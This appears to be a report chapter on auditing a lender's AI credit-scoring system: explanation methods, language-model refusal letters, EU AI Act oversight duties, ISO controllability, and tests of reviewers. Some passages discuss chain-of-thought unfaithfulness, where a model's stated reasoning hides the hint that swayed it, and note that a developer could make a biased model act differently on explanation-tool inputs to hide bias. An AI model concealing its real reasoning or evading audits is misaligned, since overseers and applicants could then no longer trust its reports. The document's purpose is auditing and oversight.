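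Results on lending data are similar. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) used a public set of 32,581 loan applications to compare SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, with LIME, which tries inputs close to the real one and fits a simple model to the results. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important facts but agreed only weakly on the order, with a rank correlation of 0.43. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) reports that on German credit data, LIME shared only six top facts with the SHAP methods. Both comparisons measure importance across many applicants, so they don't show how often the main reason for a single refusal would change with the method.

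Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, come closer to that question. They simulated credit records and used Shapley values to explain each refusal twice, comparing the applicant with 50 people who had only just passed. They drew the 50 at random for one explanation and chose those most similar to the applicant for the other. The leading reason changed for 32% of refused applicants, although the model, the applicant and the method were the same. In an extreme case they selected, the leading reason switched from missed payments to card debt because everyone in the similar group had also missed payments.

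In the United States, Regulation B governs notices of refused credit. Its official commentary describes comparing an applicant with people who narrowly passed or with all applicants. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a comparison close to the standard for approval, because the notice should show people where they fell short. That seems right, but it leaves open whether to compare the applicant with a random selection of people who narrowly passed or with those similar to the applicant.

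No single correct method settles these questions, but the auditor can check that the lender chose a method and a comparison group in advance, recorded why, and uses them for everyone. A lender that chose after seeing the results could pick whichever method gave the least embarrassing reason. Secondary reasons also deserve less trust than the main ones. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), a case study of Taiwanese credit card data, found that the strongest and weakest predictors tended to keep their ranks from one model to another, while those in the middle often moved.

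### When a language model gives the reasons

The lender also uses a language model to turn the result into a letter, and the model can misstate that result. Pratama and Tseng built a similar system. They gave a small language model the four facts that contributed most to a risk estimate, along with whether each raised or lowered the risk, and told it to write two or three sentences for a lay reader. In the case they audited, the text described three facts as raising the risk when the attributions showed that they lowered it.

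That result comes from one case and a 2.7-billion-parameter model, tiny by the standards of December 2026, so it doesn't give an error rate for the lender's tool. Its lesson about controls is more general. Pratama and Tseng had restricted what went into the model and removed the randomness from its output, both common recommendations, but nothing in their system checked the finished text. They conclude that a lender must verify the text after the model writes it.

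An auditor who asks a language model why it chose a reason may not get an accurate account. Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text reads like a record of how they reached the answer. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a common way to test whether a model's explanation is accurate. The researchers asked three small models multi-step questions and recorded the answers. They then asked again with an added line saying that a Stanford professor favoured a different answer, which they had picked at random from the remaining options. They counted only the cases in which the model switched to the professor's answer. The hint very probably caused those switches, so the researchers could check whether the model's written reasoning reflected it.

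The paper also argues that this test can mislead, because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and a model can mention the hint in a final check even if the hint didn't influence the earlier steps. Searching the text for the word "professor" is therefore not enough to tell whether the reasoning is faithful.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews other experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same after the reasoning is corrupted, it probably didn't depend on that reasoning. Another study in the review found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, but it tried only one kind of hint on one set of exam questions. The results vary with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a rate from a published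 experiment wouldn't apply to refusal letters.

The auditor can measure how often the lender's own tool discloses what influenced the reasons it gives. Suppose the auditor takes copies of 100 refused applications and adds a note that a branch manager suspects the applicant's job is the problem. The main reason in the letter changes to the applicant's job in 40 cases, and the tool's written reasoning mentions the note in 10 of those. The disclosure rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. The other 60 cases are left out because the main reason didn't change, so they can't show whether the tool would disclose that it had followed the note. A result like that would be a good reason not to accept the tool's own account as evidence.

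### The lender's 60 letters

The auditor randomly selects 60 letters from one month's automatic refusals. Refusals by reviewers need a separate test because a reviewer may have had a good reason that was not in the model.

Two people read each letter separately and write down the main reason it gives, without seeing the score. The auditor compares these reasons with the 30 facts that the lender sends to the scoring company. A ratio counts as a match if the model could calculate it from two of those facts. In nine letters, the main reason is something the lender never sends, such as how long the applicant has lived at their address, so the scoring model can't have used it.

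Nine out of 60 is 15%, and the 95% interval by Wilson's formula runs from about 8% to 26%. If the lender sent 6,000 such letters that month, between 480 and 1,560 of them probably gave a main reason that the model didn't use. The auditor can conclude that the problem isn't confined to a few letters, but can't tell whether it affects one in ten or one in four.

If the criterion applies to every letter, each of the nine is a failure and the interval matters less. If the lender had agreed to tolerate a 5% failure rate, the whole interval would be above the limit. With a tolerance of 10%, the result would be unclear and the auditor would need to test more letters. The same rate in a sample of 300 would give an interval of about 11% to 19%.

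Reporting that the other 85% of letters are accurate would be a serious mistake, because the auditor has shown only that their main reasons are among the facts the lender sends. The model may not use some of those facts, and others may have had little effect on the score or even raised it.

The 51 matches may mean almost nothing. Without the vendor's list of facts, the lender may have no reasons to pass on to the language model. Suppose the tool receives only the application file, which contains 35 facts, including the 30 that go to the scoring company. If it picked one fact at random for each letter, it would choose one of the 30 in about 51 of the 60 letters. The auditor should find out what information the tool receives before relying on the matches.

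The specialist then scores the 51 applications again, using two tests. The first replaces the stated fact with a near-passer's value to show whether the score depended on it. The second puts the applicant's value in a near-passer's file to show whether the fact could lower a score by itself, which catches cases where either of two facts would have been enough to lower it. The auditor can be fairly confident about the letter if the tests agree, but should report it as disputed if they conflict, rather than choose the test that gives a cleaner total.

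The specialist should use real applications as far as possible, because a developer could make a biased model behave differently on the artificial inputs that explanation tools use. Phillips and colleagues describe how this could hide the model's bias.

The sample also doesn't show that the lender wrongly refused anyone, or that the scoring model is at fault. It covers one month and one version of the letter tool, and an update to the tool or the scoring model could change the rate.

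A US lender would have a more pressing problem, because under the official commentary that Shanklin and colleagues quote, a notice may give only reasons that counted in the scoring and must include all the main ones. A letter citing the applicant's address appears to break the first rule, and it also breaks the second if it leaves out the real reason. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a short letter with the right reason would be enough.

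The lender can fix this by getting the main reasons for each score from the vendor, passing only those reasons to the language model, and having software check the finished letter against them before it is sent. If the vendor won't provide the reasons, the lender should question whether it can use the vendor's scores for automatic refusals.

### Interpretable models or explanations afterwards

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) proposes avoiding much of this trouble by using interpretable models, which people can read directly. Rudin argues that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practices and can cause serious harm. On this view, a developer should use a black box for a high-stakes decision only after proving that no interpretable model is as accurate.

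The three-fact example supports part of the argument. The two specialists disagreed because card debt and history had a joint effect. In a scorecard that only adds up points, each fact's effect is the same in any order, so both methods give the same answer for the same comparison. The lender would still have to choose whom to compare the applicant with, but could explain the result with simple arithmetic. A vendor would also find it harder to hide anything in a scorecard.

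The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate, and inaccurate scores hurt applicants too. Pratama and Tseng say the advantage of modern methods over simple regression is so large that lenders are unwilling to give it up. Sudjianto and Burakov show how a simple scorecard can go wrong, using a simulation in which a short credit history raised the risk for some people and lowered it for others, depending on their card debt. Where the effect of credit history was sizeable, the scorecard's traditional fixed values had the right direction in only 28% of cases. Because they designed that effect themselves, the simulation shows that a scorecard can miss it but doesn't measure how often this happens in real lending.

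A more complex model isn't always much better, however. Of 1,422 defaults, Pratama and Tseng's most elaborate model caught only six more than a well-tuned random forest at their chosen cut-off. A random forest combines many decision trees and is also hard to read, so this comparison doesn't show whether a scorecard would do as well. Some interpretable models also allow for some joint effects, although one with hundreds of rules may be unreadable in practice.

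I think Rudin is right about who should bear the burden of proof. The lender can ask its vendor to run a good interpretable model on the lender's past applications and report how many more defaults and wrongful refusals it would produce than the black box. If the difference is small, a model whose reasons only a specialist can reconstruct is hard to justify. If it is large, the lender has a case for keeping the black box, provided its explanations are tested.

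Changing the scoring model wouldn't correct the nine letters, though, because a language model that sees the whole application file can wrongly give an applicant's address as a reason for the decision just as easily when the score comes from a scorecard.

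## Checking that human oversight is properly designed

A reviewer who notices a wrongful refusal can help the applicant only if the lender's software lets the reviewer act on it. Suppose the three reviewers work from nine to five and can change the score of any borderline application. At five o'clock the letter tool sends the day's refusals, including those for borderline files that nobody has opened, and nobody can recall a letter once it is sent. If a reviewer corrects a score the next morning, the lender's records will be right, but the refusal letter will already have gone out.

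This could explain why the nine refusals in the auditor's sample had no log entry. Better-trained or more careful reviewers wouldn't fix it, so the auditor should check how the lender's oversight is designed before testing how well people carry it out.

### What Article 14 leaves to the deployer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the law as amended in July 2026. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

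A provider can build oversight measures into the system where that is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, it could build in a stop button and instruct the deployer to have a trained person check every refusal of someone with a short credit history.

Whichever it chooses, the provider must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can do five things:

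- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and deal with anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

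These apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives a provider some room to argue that its system needs less.

The Act requires only that the provider enable people to remain aware of automation bias. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from a German electrical engineering association, overstates this duty by including "prevention of automation bias" among the things that oversight must ensure. If the auditor copied VDE's wording into a criterion, the scoring company could rightly object that the law doesn't require prevention.

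The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The lender would have to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. (An auditor should quote the article itself, because the Commission's summary above it mentions only "competent human oversight" and isn't legally binding.) If the lender had reason to think that using the model as instructed might present a risk of the kind the Act defines, it would have to inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use, so it needs someone who can suspend the model's use.

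Neither article mentions time. An auditor could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time to read a file. The lender could reply that Article 26 preserves its freedom to organise its own resources, but that freedom covers how the lender carries out the provider's oversight measures, not whether it does. If the scoring company's instructions called for a full review of each borderline file, three minutes would be hard to defend. If they only recommended "appropriate human review", the lender would have a much better case.

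Where EU financial services law already regulates a financial institution's internal governance, the institution fulfils the Act's duty to monitor the system by following those rules. This exception doesn't cover the duty to assign human oversight to competent people with authority, so a bank can't use it to justify reviewers who lack either.

Both articles will apply to credit scoring from December 2027. Until then the auditor can use them to identify gaps, but it isn't obvious how to test some of their requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing can't easily assess effective oversight, which includes states of mind such as awareness of one's own over-reliance. According to the paper, several countries outside the EU, including South Africa and Argentina, already have less detailed rules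 on human involvement in AI decisions.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, warns that adding a human to a decision process doesn't in itself produce better outcomes and shouldn't serve to deflect accountability for the system's decisions (EDPS, 2025). If a wrongly refused applicant complained, the lender could easily deflect accountability by pointing to the reviewer's name on the file, even if the refusal letter had gone out before the reviewer opened the file.

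Spain's AI supervisory agency has published practical recommendations for use until harmonised standards arrive (AESIA, 2025). The guideline is dated 10 December 2025, and the agency planned to update it once the Digital Omnibus became law, so an auditor should look for a later version. The December text also refers to the draft European standard on oversight by its old number.

### Controllability: states, handovers and costs

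ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) covers the technical side of intervention. A system is controllable if it can show its state to a controller and can accept and carry out instructions from the controller that change that state.

The lender's scoring software meets both conditions for the score. The reviewer sees 540, enters a different number, and the record changes. The software meets neither condition for the letter, because the screen doesn't show whether the letter has gone out and there is no command to recall it.

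The letter tool isn't part of the scoring company's product, but the lender is responsible for the whole process. ISO/IEC's definition of a system supports considering the process as a whole, since according to a note in the definition, a complete system includes the programs, services and staff needed to operate it.

A state is a stage of a system's operation. ISO/IEC recommend that each state be meaningful to the business, observable by qualified people, reachable through defined operations, and long enough for someone to test it or act on it. At the lender, an application might be scored, under review, waiting for its letter to go out, or finished. The wait for the letter lasts most of the day for an application scored at 9:05 a.m., but only a minute for one scored at 4:59 p.m.

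ISO/IEC define a safe state as one that doesn't have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control. All other states, including uncertain ones, are unsafe. Suppose the head of lending discovers a fault and stops the scoring model, but the letter tool is still running and nobody knows how many of the waiting refusals depend on faulty scores. By this definition, the lender is in an unsafe state even though the stop button worked.

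Holding every letter as well would be safer, but the delay could harm an applicant who needs an answer by Friday to buy a house. The lender has to decide in advance which consequences it will accept when it stops the model, because a manager with only ten minutes is unlikely to decide well.

Control also has to pass from one person to another. In ISO/IEC's terms, a control point is part of the interface where someone can apply a control, such as a switch. In a transfer of control, one controller releases a set of control points and another takes them over, which can include confirming the handover. The transfer doesn't change what the system is doing. On Friday evening, for example, the head of lending might hand a deputy the authority to stop the model. If the deputy never confirms, each may believe all weekend that the other is responsible. The auditor can ask for records of the last five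 handovers, then telephone the deputy on a Saturday to check that the handover worked.

The cost of control covers the resources spent, including time, and any effects on the outside world. Overturning a refusal before five o'clock takes about six minutes of a reviewer's time. Doing it the next day also takes a phone call and a second letter, and by then the applicant may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. ISO/IEC say that a transfer of control should ideally stay within reasonable limits of time and complexity and cause little interruption. What counts as "reasonable" depends on the case, so the lender needs to set its own limits.

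The worst case is an "out of control state", in which a system can't receive or carry out feasible instructions, for example because it has lost its connection. If the lender can stop the model only through the scoring company's website, a fault at that company could disable the stop command when the lender needs it. The lender would avoid this by having a switch in its own software that stops the software from acting on new scores.

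TS 8200 has separate clauses on functional and non-functional tests of controllability, with example records in its annexes. At the lender, a functional test could check whether changing a score works, and a non-functional test could measure how long the change takes when 400 files are waiting.

Passing such tests is necessary for human oversight but not sufficient. ISO/IEC call controllability a technical prerequisite of oversight, but their "controller" can be an external agent other than a human. A program that automatically blocked unusual scores could make a system controllable without involving a person.

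### The draft guide to oversight by people

ISO/IEC's draft 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), extends TS 8200 from control in general to monitoring and control by people. It applies to all types of organisations and to the whole life of an AI system, so the lender could use it directly, though only as guidance.

The main international ballot on the draft of ISO/IEC 42105 opened on 24 November 2025 and was due to last 12 weeks. In Germany, the public comment period for ISO/IEC's text ended on 16 February 2026. ETUC gave the ballot's closing date as 19 February and called the ballot final, but ISO and IEC can hold another vote on a final draft if comments lead to technical changes. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, still listed 42105 as under development in July. An auditor who wants to use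 it should check its status and cite it as a draft unless ISO and IEC have published it.

### The European draft and its headings

The European draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, appears to be the most testable of these texts because it breaks oversight down into specific functions and times. The discussion below of risk scenarios, reaction time, types of measure, intervention functions, automation bias and biometric identification is based only on the headings in the table of contents published by DIN. These headings show what the draft covers, but not what it requires, what counts as a pass, or whether a provision uses "shall" or "should". The lender's examples illustrate the headings, and an auditor needs the full text before citing any of them as a criterion.

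The draft starts from risk management. A provider identifies risk scenarios, considers how much time there is to react, then selects and documents oversight measures. This order makes sense because the time available depends on what could go wrong.

If the lender's model wrongly refuses a borderline applicant, a reviewer has until five o'clock to stop the letter. For an application scored at 4:55, the reviewer has only five minutes even if no other files are waiting, and a careful review takes six. If a faulty update doubled automatic refusals from 300 to 600 a day, a manager who reads a monthly report might not notice until the lender had sent 6,000 extra refusals over 20 working days. A daily alert would reduce that to about 300, provided somebody acted on it.

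The draft has three categories of measure, which differ in when a person becomes involved.

| Measure | Possible use at the lender | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective review | Each week, a senior officer checks a sample of automatic refusals | The applicant has already received the letter |
| Alert-triggered intervention | Software flags applicants with short credit histories and holds their letters for a reviewer | The software doesn't flag an unfamiliar kind of error |
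| Continuous monitoring | A manager watches the refusal rate during the day and can stop the model | A normal overall rate hides a problem for a small group |

The lender's present review of borderline files doesn't fit into one category. It resembles alert-triggered intervention because a borderline score triggers it, but the reviewers handle a steady flow of 400 files rather than occasional alarms. Whatever the lender calls it, the auditor should ask whether the reviewer can act before the harm occurs. Retrospective review is reasonable for harm that the lender can fully undo, but a poor choice when a refusal could make someone lose a house.

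One heading covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. A system that blocks fraudulent card payments in a fraction of a second is a plausible example, because no person could check each payment in time. The lender's 1,600 automatic decisions don't fit this heading, because a loan decision can wait until the next day. Reviewing them at six minutes each would take 160 hours a day, or 23 more reviewers, which would be very expensive but technically feasible. An auditor should be suspicious if a provider or deployer claims that human review is impossible when it is only expensive.

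Two other headings under risk management, "Overload and conflict" and "Review of oversight assignments", seem directly relevant to the lender, which never reconsidered its reviewers' assignment when their daily load rose from 150 files to 400. If the final standard sets firm requirements under these headings, it could supply the workload requirements that Articles 14 and 26 lack. But the duty would fall mainly on the provider, who can specify how many files a reviewer should handle but cannot hire reviewers for the lender.

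The draft also sets conditions for measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, including "Limitations on residual risk". This could close a gap in Article 14. Without a limit, a scoring company might sell a poor model with an instruction to check every output, then blame its customers for any mistake they missed. The level of protection depends on how the limit is worded.

The functions a person can use to intervene also have separate headings. The Act uses the same terms but doesn't explain how they differ in practice, so the lender and its auditor could define them as follows.

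| Function | Meaning at the lender | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard | The reviewer sets the score aside and decides from the file | Yes, if there is time to read the file |
| Override | The reviewer replaces a recommended refusal with an approval before it takes effect | Yes, until five o'clock |
| Reverse | The reviewer undoes a refusal that has already taken effect | Only in the lender's records |
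| Safe state | The lender stops the model and holds the letters that depend on it | No, the letter tool keeps running |

The third row raises a legal difficulty. Article 14 concerns reversing the system's output, and the scoring model's output is a score, so the scoring company can argue that its reverse function works perfectly. Since oversight is meant to minimise risks to people, I think a good criterion has to check that a reversal reaches the applicant. But the scoring company can't be expected to recall a letter sent by a tool it didn't supply, so the lender should adopt this criterion itself.

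The draft has one heading for awareness of automation bias and another for testing it. The testing section could go further than the Act, which mentions only awareness, but both headings and the start of the next subject fall on the same page, leaving little room for a detailed test method. A provider's test would also have limited value for the lender if it used rested volunteers with plenty of time. The Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, but fatigue, workload and pressure from managers arise at the deployer, so the lender would still have to test its own reviewers.

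### Two people for every face

Remote biometric identification has a stricter rule. Under Article 14, the deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, so in some countries it may not cover a police search.

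The draft's headings suggest that a provider could put the rule into practice by technically preventing unreviewed identification outputs and by keeping the reviewers independent. An auditor could test the technical control by trying to obtain a match that nobody has reviewed. To test independence, the auditor could check whether one reviewer can see the other's answer before giving their own. If so, the second confirmation may be little more than agreement with the first.

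The lender's main design fault is that letters can go out without a review, so a technical block would be much more useful than applying the biometric rule of two separate reviews to loan refusals. With 400 borderline files and no new staff, reviewing each file twice would leave about 95 seconds per review. The auditor can recommend the block as good practice, but can't cite the biometric rules as a requirement for credit scoring.

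### What happened to the public enquiry

The German comment period for the draft closed on 7 October 2026, and DIN's page doesn't show the result. Two weeks later, European Parliament Research still listed the draft as under development, so following it creates no presumption of conformity with Article 14.

An auditor who builds criteria on the 2026 text should expect to revise them, whatever the result of the enquiry. If it went badly, CEN and CENELEC may have to rework the draft, as they did with EN 18286. If it went well, they could publish the draft through their shortened process without answering the comments, and they have said that JTC 21 will begin preparing the next version immediately after publication.

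### A checklist of five elements

These documents overlap enough to support a short design checklist. Reviewers need the authority to act, the right information, the competence to use it, enough time, and a control that works.

| Element | Support | Evidence to request | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Article 26; guidance in Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 | Job descriptions, system permissions, and the names of the person who can stop the model and a deputy | A reviewer must ask a manager before overturning a refusal |
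| Information | Article 14; first condition of TS 8200 | The provider's instructions and a look at the reviewer's screen during real work | A reviewer can't tell whether the letter has gone |
| Competence | Article 26; clause 7.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 | Training records and reviewers' answers about past files | A reviewer reads a score of 540 as a 54% chance of repayment |
| Time | Cost of control in TS 8200; headings on reaction time and overload in prEN 18229-3 | The measured length of a careful review, daily workload, and the time between score and letter | Letters go out before anyone opens the files |
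| Working control | Article 14; second condition of TS 8200; headings on intervention functions in prEN 18229-3 | A trial with an invented applicant, including what the applicant receives | The record changes but the applicant hears nothing |

Time has the weakest support of the five. TS 8200 explains that control takes time but does not specify how much a reviewer should have, and the European headings come from an unfinished draft written for providers. For now, the best basis is the criterion on review times that the auditor proposed, provided the lender has accepted it.

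An overall score would be misleading because the elements depend on each other. A lender that has four of the five elements but lacks a working control would score well, even though its well-informed reviewers may be unable to stop wrongful refusals.

Auditors also need to apply the checklist separately to each person who oversees the system. The manager responsible for the 1,600 automatic decisions needs authority to stop the model and a report that shows when to do so. That manager needs to react before too many letters have gone out, and the six minutes per file is irrelevant to them.

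### The letter that nobody can recall

The auditor can test the lender's design in an afternoon, using a copy of the software and an invented applicant so that no real person receives a false refusal. The steps might be as follows:

1. Submit a borderline application at 4:55 and leave it unopened.
2. At five o'clock, check whether the tool sends a refusal.
3. Change the score to one that would earn approval, and record what happens to the decision and what the applicant receives.
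4. Repeat the test with another application, but stop the scoring model at 4:58 and see whether the letter still goes out.

Suppose the tool sends both refusals. After the reviewer changes the first score, the lender's database shows an approval, but no correction reaches the applicant. The log records a successful override, so an auditor who examined only the log would count it as evidence that oversight works.

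The lender meets the checklist's authority criterion for the score, which reviewers can change without a manager's approval. The control fails for letters because customer service handles them and reviewers have no authority over them. The lender also fails on information, because the screen doesn't show the letter's status and nobody has told the reviewers about the provider's warning. The finding on competence depends on the exercise with past files. The lender fails on time because reviewers have three minutes and nine seconds for a six-minute job, and the deadline doesn't account for when a file arrived.

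The trial also shows that one of the criteria the lender accepted is ambiguous. It requires that a reviewer can "overturn a refusal" and record the reason. The lender could say that its reviewers do this, because they change the database, but the auditor meant that the applicant would no longer be refused. A better criterion would be: "When a reviewer overturns a refusal, no refusal letter goes out, or, if one has already gone, the lender tells the applicant of the new decision by the end of the next working day."

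One way management could repair the design is to hold every borderline letter until a reviewer has recorded a decision. That would end unreviewed refusals but expose the staff shortage. If reviewers took six minutes per file, the backlog would grow by 190 files a day, leaving 950 applicants waiting after a five-day week. The lender would then have to hire reviewers, narrow the borderline range or accept the delay. If managers instead told reviewers to work faster, the software would pass the trial, but the reviews would be no better than before.

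The lender could also send each letter one working day after the decision. This would let reviewers correct mistakes they noticed overnight, but everyone would wait an extra day. It would not address unopened files unless the lender also added the hold.

The lender also needs a procedure for refusals that it overturns after sending the letter, because neither change will catch every mistake. Someone should call the applicant, confirm the new decision in writing and ask whether the refusal has already caused a loss, since the applicant may have taken out a loan elsewhere that the new decision can't undo.

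## Testing whether human oversight works in practice

Suppose the lender changes its software to hold every borderline refusal until a reviewer has recorded a decision. The auditor can confirm in an afternoon that the hold works. Finding out whether the reviewers notice wrong scores takes longer, and studies of people in similar jobs give some reason to doubt that they do.

### Experiments on people who receive AI advice

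The closest match to the lender's situation is an experiment for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI system programmed to be fair or a generic one that discriminated. The researchers also held interviews and workshops with participants and with experts on fair AI.

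The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, so they clearly weren't approving everything the machine proposed. But they were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. They tended to accept recommendations that matched their own preferences, especially for candidates similar to themselves.

In its summary of the study, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. Using the fair system reduced gender bias but didn't eliminate it. A lender worried about discrimination would therefore be unwise to keep a biased model and rely on human reviewers to correct it.

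Reviewers can miss discrimination partly because they see one file at a time, and it often shows only across many files. Suppose the model recommends refusing 50% of the women and 40% of the men in the borderline range, and after review the lender refuses 48% and 38%. The reviewers have changed some decisions, but the gap is still 10 percentage points. The auditor should ask for refusal rates by group before and after review, where the law allows the lender to hold that data.

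The experiment doesn't predict how many wrongful refusals the lender's reviewers would catch. Some of the model's errors concern short credit histories, which a reviewer who knows about the provider's warning can spot in a single file.

### Skills that may fade

Reviewers may also become worse at judging cases for themselves. The best-known evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the study in detail.

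Four Polish centres introduced software that points out possible growths during colonoscopy. Researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software, some in the three months before its introduction and the rest in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

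That is a large fall in an outcome that matters to patients, but the study wasn't randomised. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find, or something else may have changed over those months. The review treats the result as an early signal, and its search found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues' *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2026), a prospective trial among doctors with different levels of experience, is also worth reading before relying on the finding.

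Judging loan applications is different from looking for growths, so the six-point drop doesn't apply to the lender. The lender should still test whether its three reviewers are losing skill, because they are its only backup if the model fails. Once a year, each could decide 20 closed applications with the score hidden, and the auditor could compare their answers with those of senior lending officers. The lender should run the first test before reviewers start using a model. Otherwise, a poor result might only mean that they had always judged applications poorly.

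### Green's objection and the case for reviewers

Green (2021) argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. After surveying 41 policies on government algorithms, Green concludes that people are generally unable to do the oversight the policies expect of them. The policies then make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because people assume someone will catch the mistakes. They also let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm the algorithms cause.

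Something similar could easily happen at the lender. Suppose the board had doubts about the scoring model but approved it because human reviewers would check the borderline cases. If the reviewers catch few errors, the main effect of including them has been to get the model approved.

Green proposes moving the main responsibility from individual overseers to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show empirical evidence for any human oversight it proposes. The public would then review the justification democratically, and the agency couldn't adopt the algorithm without approval.

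There are still good arguments for keeping reviewers. HIIG, a German research institute that studies the internet and society, concluded from a case study of credit lending that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases, which are roughly the ones the lender sends to its reviewers. *Better together*, an article on human oversight under the AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, alongside non-discrimination. Reviewers who can listen to an applicant's circumstances and answer for the decision may therefore be valuable even if they catch few of the model's errors.

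Both arguments are about what human judgement can contribute under decent conditions, so they don't help much if the reviewer has three minutes and never speaks to the applicant. An overworked reviewer is also easy to blame, which is close to Green's point about accountability.

Green would accept human oversight if there were evidence that it works, which narrows the disagreement. An auditor can supply some of that evidence. The second stage is harder to apply to a private company, because the public has no vote on whether a lender buys a scoring model. The lender could at least publish its test results so that a consumer body can question them. Until it has some results, it shouldn't count human review as a safeguard when deciding whether the model is acceptable.

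### Time per file

Workload is the easiest thing to measure. Green gives tight schedules and large caseloads as one reason human oversight of Gmail's spam protection doesn't always work (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

The lender's reviewers have 1,260 minutes a day for 400 applications, or an average of 3.15 minutes each. A careful review takes six. The average would be the same if they spent six minutes on each of 210 files and no time on the other 190, so the auditor needs the time spent on each file, which they can calculate from the access log if it includes closing times.

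Sorting these review times by hour helps the auditor see whether reviews get shorter during the day. If the median review takes four minutes before noon but 90 seconds after four o'clock, applicants whose files reach a reviewer late in the day are being treated differently. The auditor can then check whether reviewers also change fewer recommendations after four o'clock.

The time recorded for a single file can mislead. A file that stayed open for 40 minutes may mean that the reviewer went to lunch, and 30 seconds may be plenty if the applicant has withdrawn. More importantly, while too little time is strong evidence that careful review isn't taking place, enough time is only weak evidence that it is, because reviewers may not use the time well. If the lender doubled the team to six, each file would get 6.3 minutes, and the reviewers could still accept every score.

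### How often reviewers change a recommendation

The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers change. It becomes informative when the auditor compares it with how often the model is wrong.

Suppose 10% of the model's recommendations on borderline files are wrong. That is 40 errors a day, made up of the 20 wrongful refusals the lender has already estimated and 20 wrongful approvals. The reviewers change 2% of recommendations, or eight a day. Even if all eight changes are right, they correct only a fifth of the errors.

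The eight changes could correct at most a fifth of the 40 wrong recommendations. If five of them fix an error and the other three make a correct recommendation wrong, 38 decisions are still wrong at the end of the day. The auditor should read the changed files as well as count them, and leave out any change that never reached the applicant.

The override rate alone is weak evidence of whether human oversight works. If the model were wrong in 1% of cases and reviewers changed 2% of its outputs, at least half of those changes would be mistakes. A high rate isn't reassuring either, because reviewers may reject good and bad advice equally often, as professionals did in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

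The estimate of "a fifth" therefore depends on the model's 10% error rate. To estimate that rate, two senior officers could each decide a random sample of 100 borderline files without seeing the score or the reviewer's decision. If the model was wrong in ten of them, the 95% interval for its error rate would run from about 6% to 17%. The most that the reviewers could be correcting would then be between about 11% and 36% of the errors, so "a fifth" is only a rough estimate.

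The senior officers may also disagree about what the right decision was. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that oversight under Article 14 of the Act covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy, and that EU non-discrimination law relies heavily on context and judges' intuition. It argues that an overseer wouldn't have to adopt the provider's statistical definition of fairness. If people can reasonably differ about the right outcome, it is much harder to show that automation bias led a reviewer to the wrong one.

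The auditor can limit the calculation to files on which both officers agree, and report how many they disagreed on. If they disagreed on 15 out of 100, the calculation leaves out 15 of the most ambiguous cases, where human judgement is supposed to matter most.

### Planted errors

A planted error is a test file in which the auditor knows that the model's recommendation is wrong. The auditor mixes these files into the reviewers' ordinary work and counts how many they catch. The lender has tested its reviewers once, but they knew it was a test and had only 150 borderline files a day. Planted files show how they perform at their present workload.

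Suppose the auditor plants 20 wrongful refusals over four weeks and the reviewers catch five. The catch rate is 25%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 11% to 47%. The interval is wide, but all of it is below the 80% minimum the board had set, so the result is a clear failure.

A test of this size would be much less useful for showing that the reviewers succeed. If they had caught 18 of the 20, the interval would run from about 70% to 97%, and the auditor couldn't be confident that they meet the 80% standard. Only a perfect score would put the whole interval above 80%. An auditor who expects the reviewers to do well should therefore plan to use more files.

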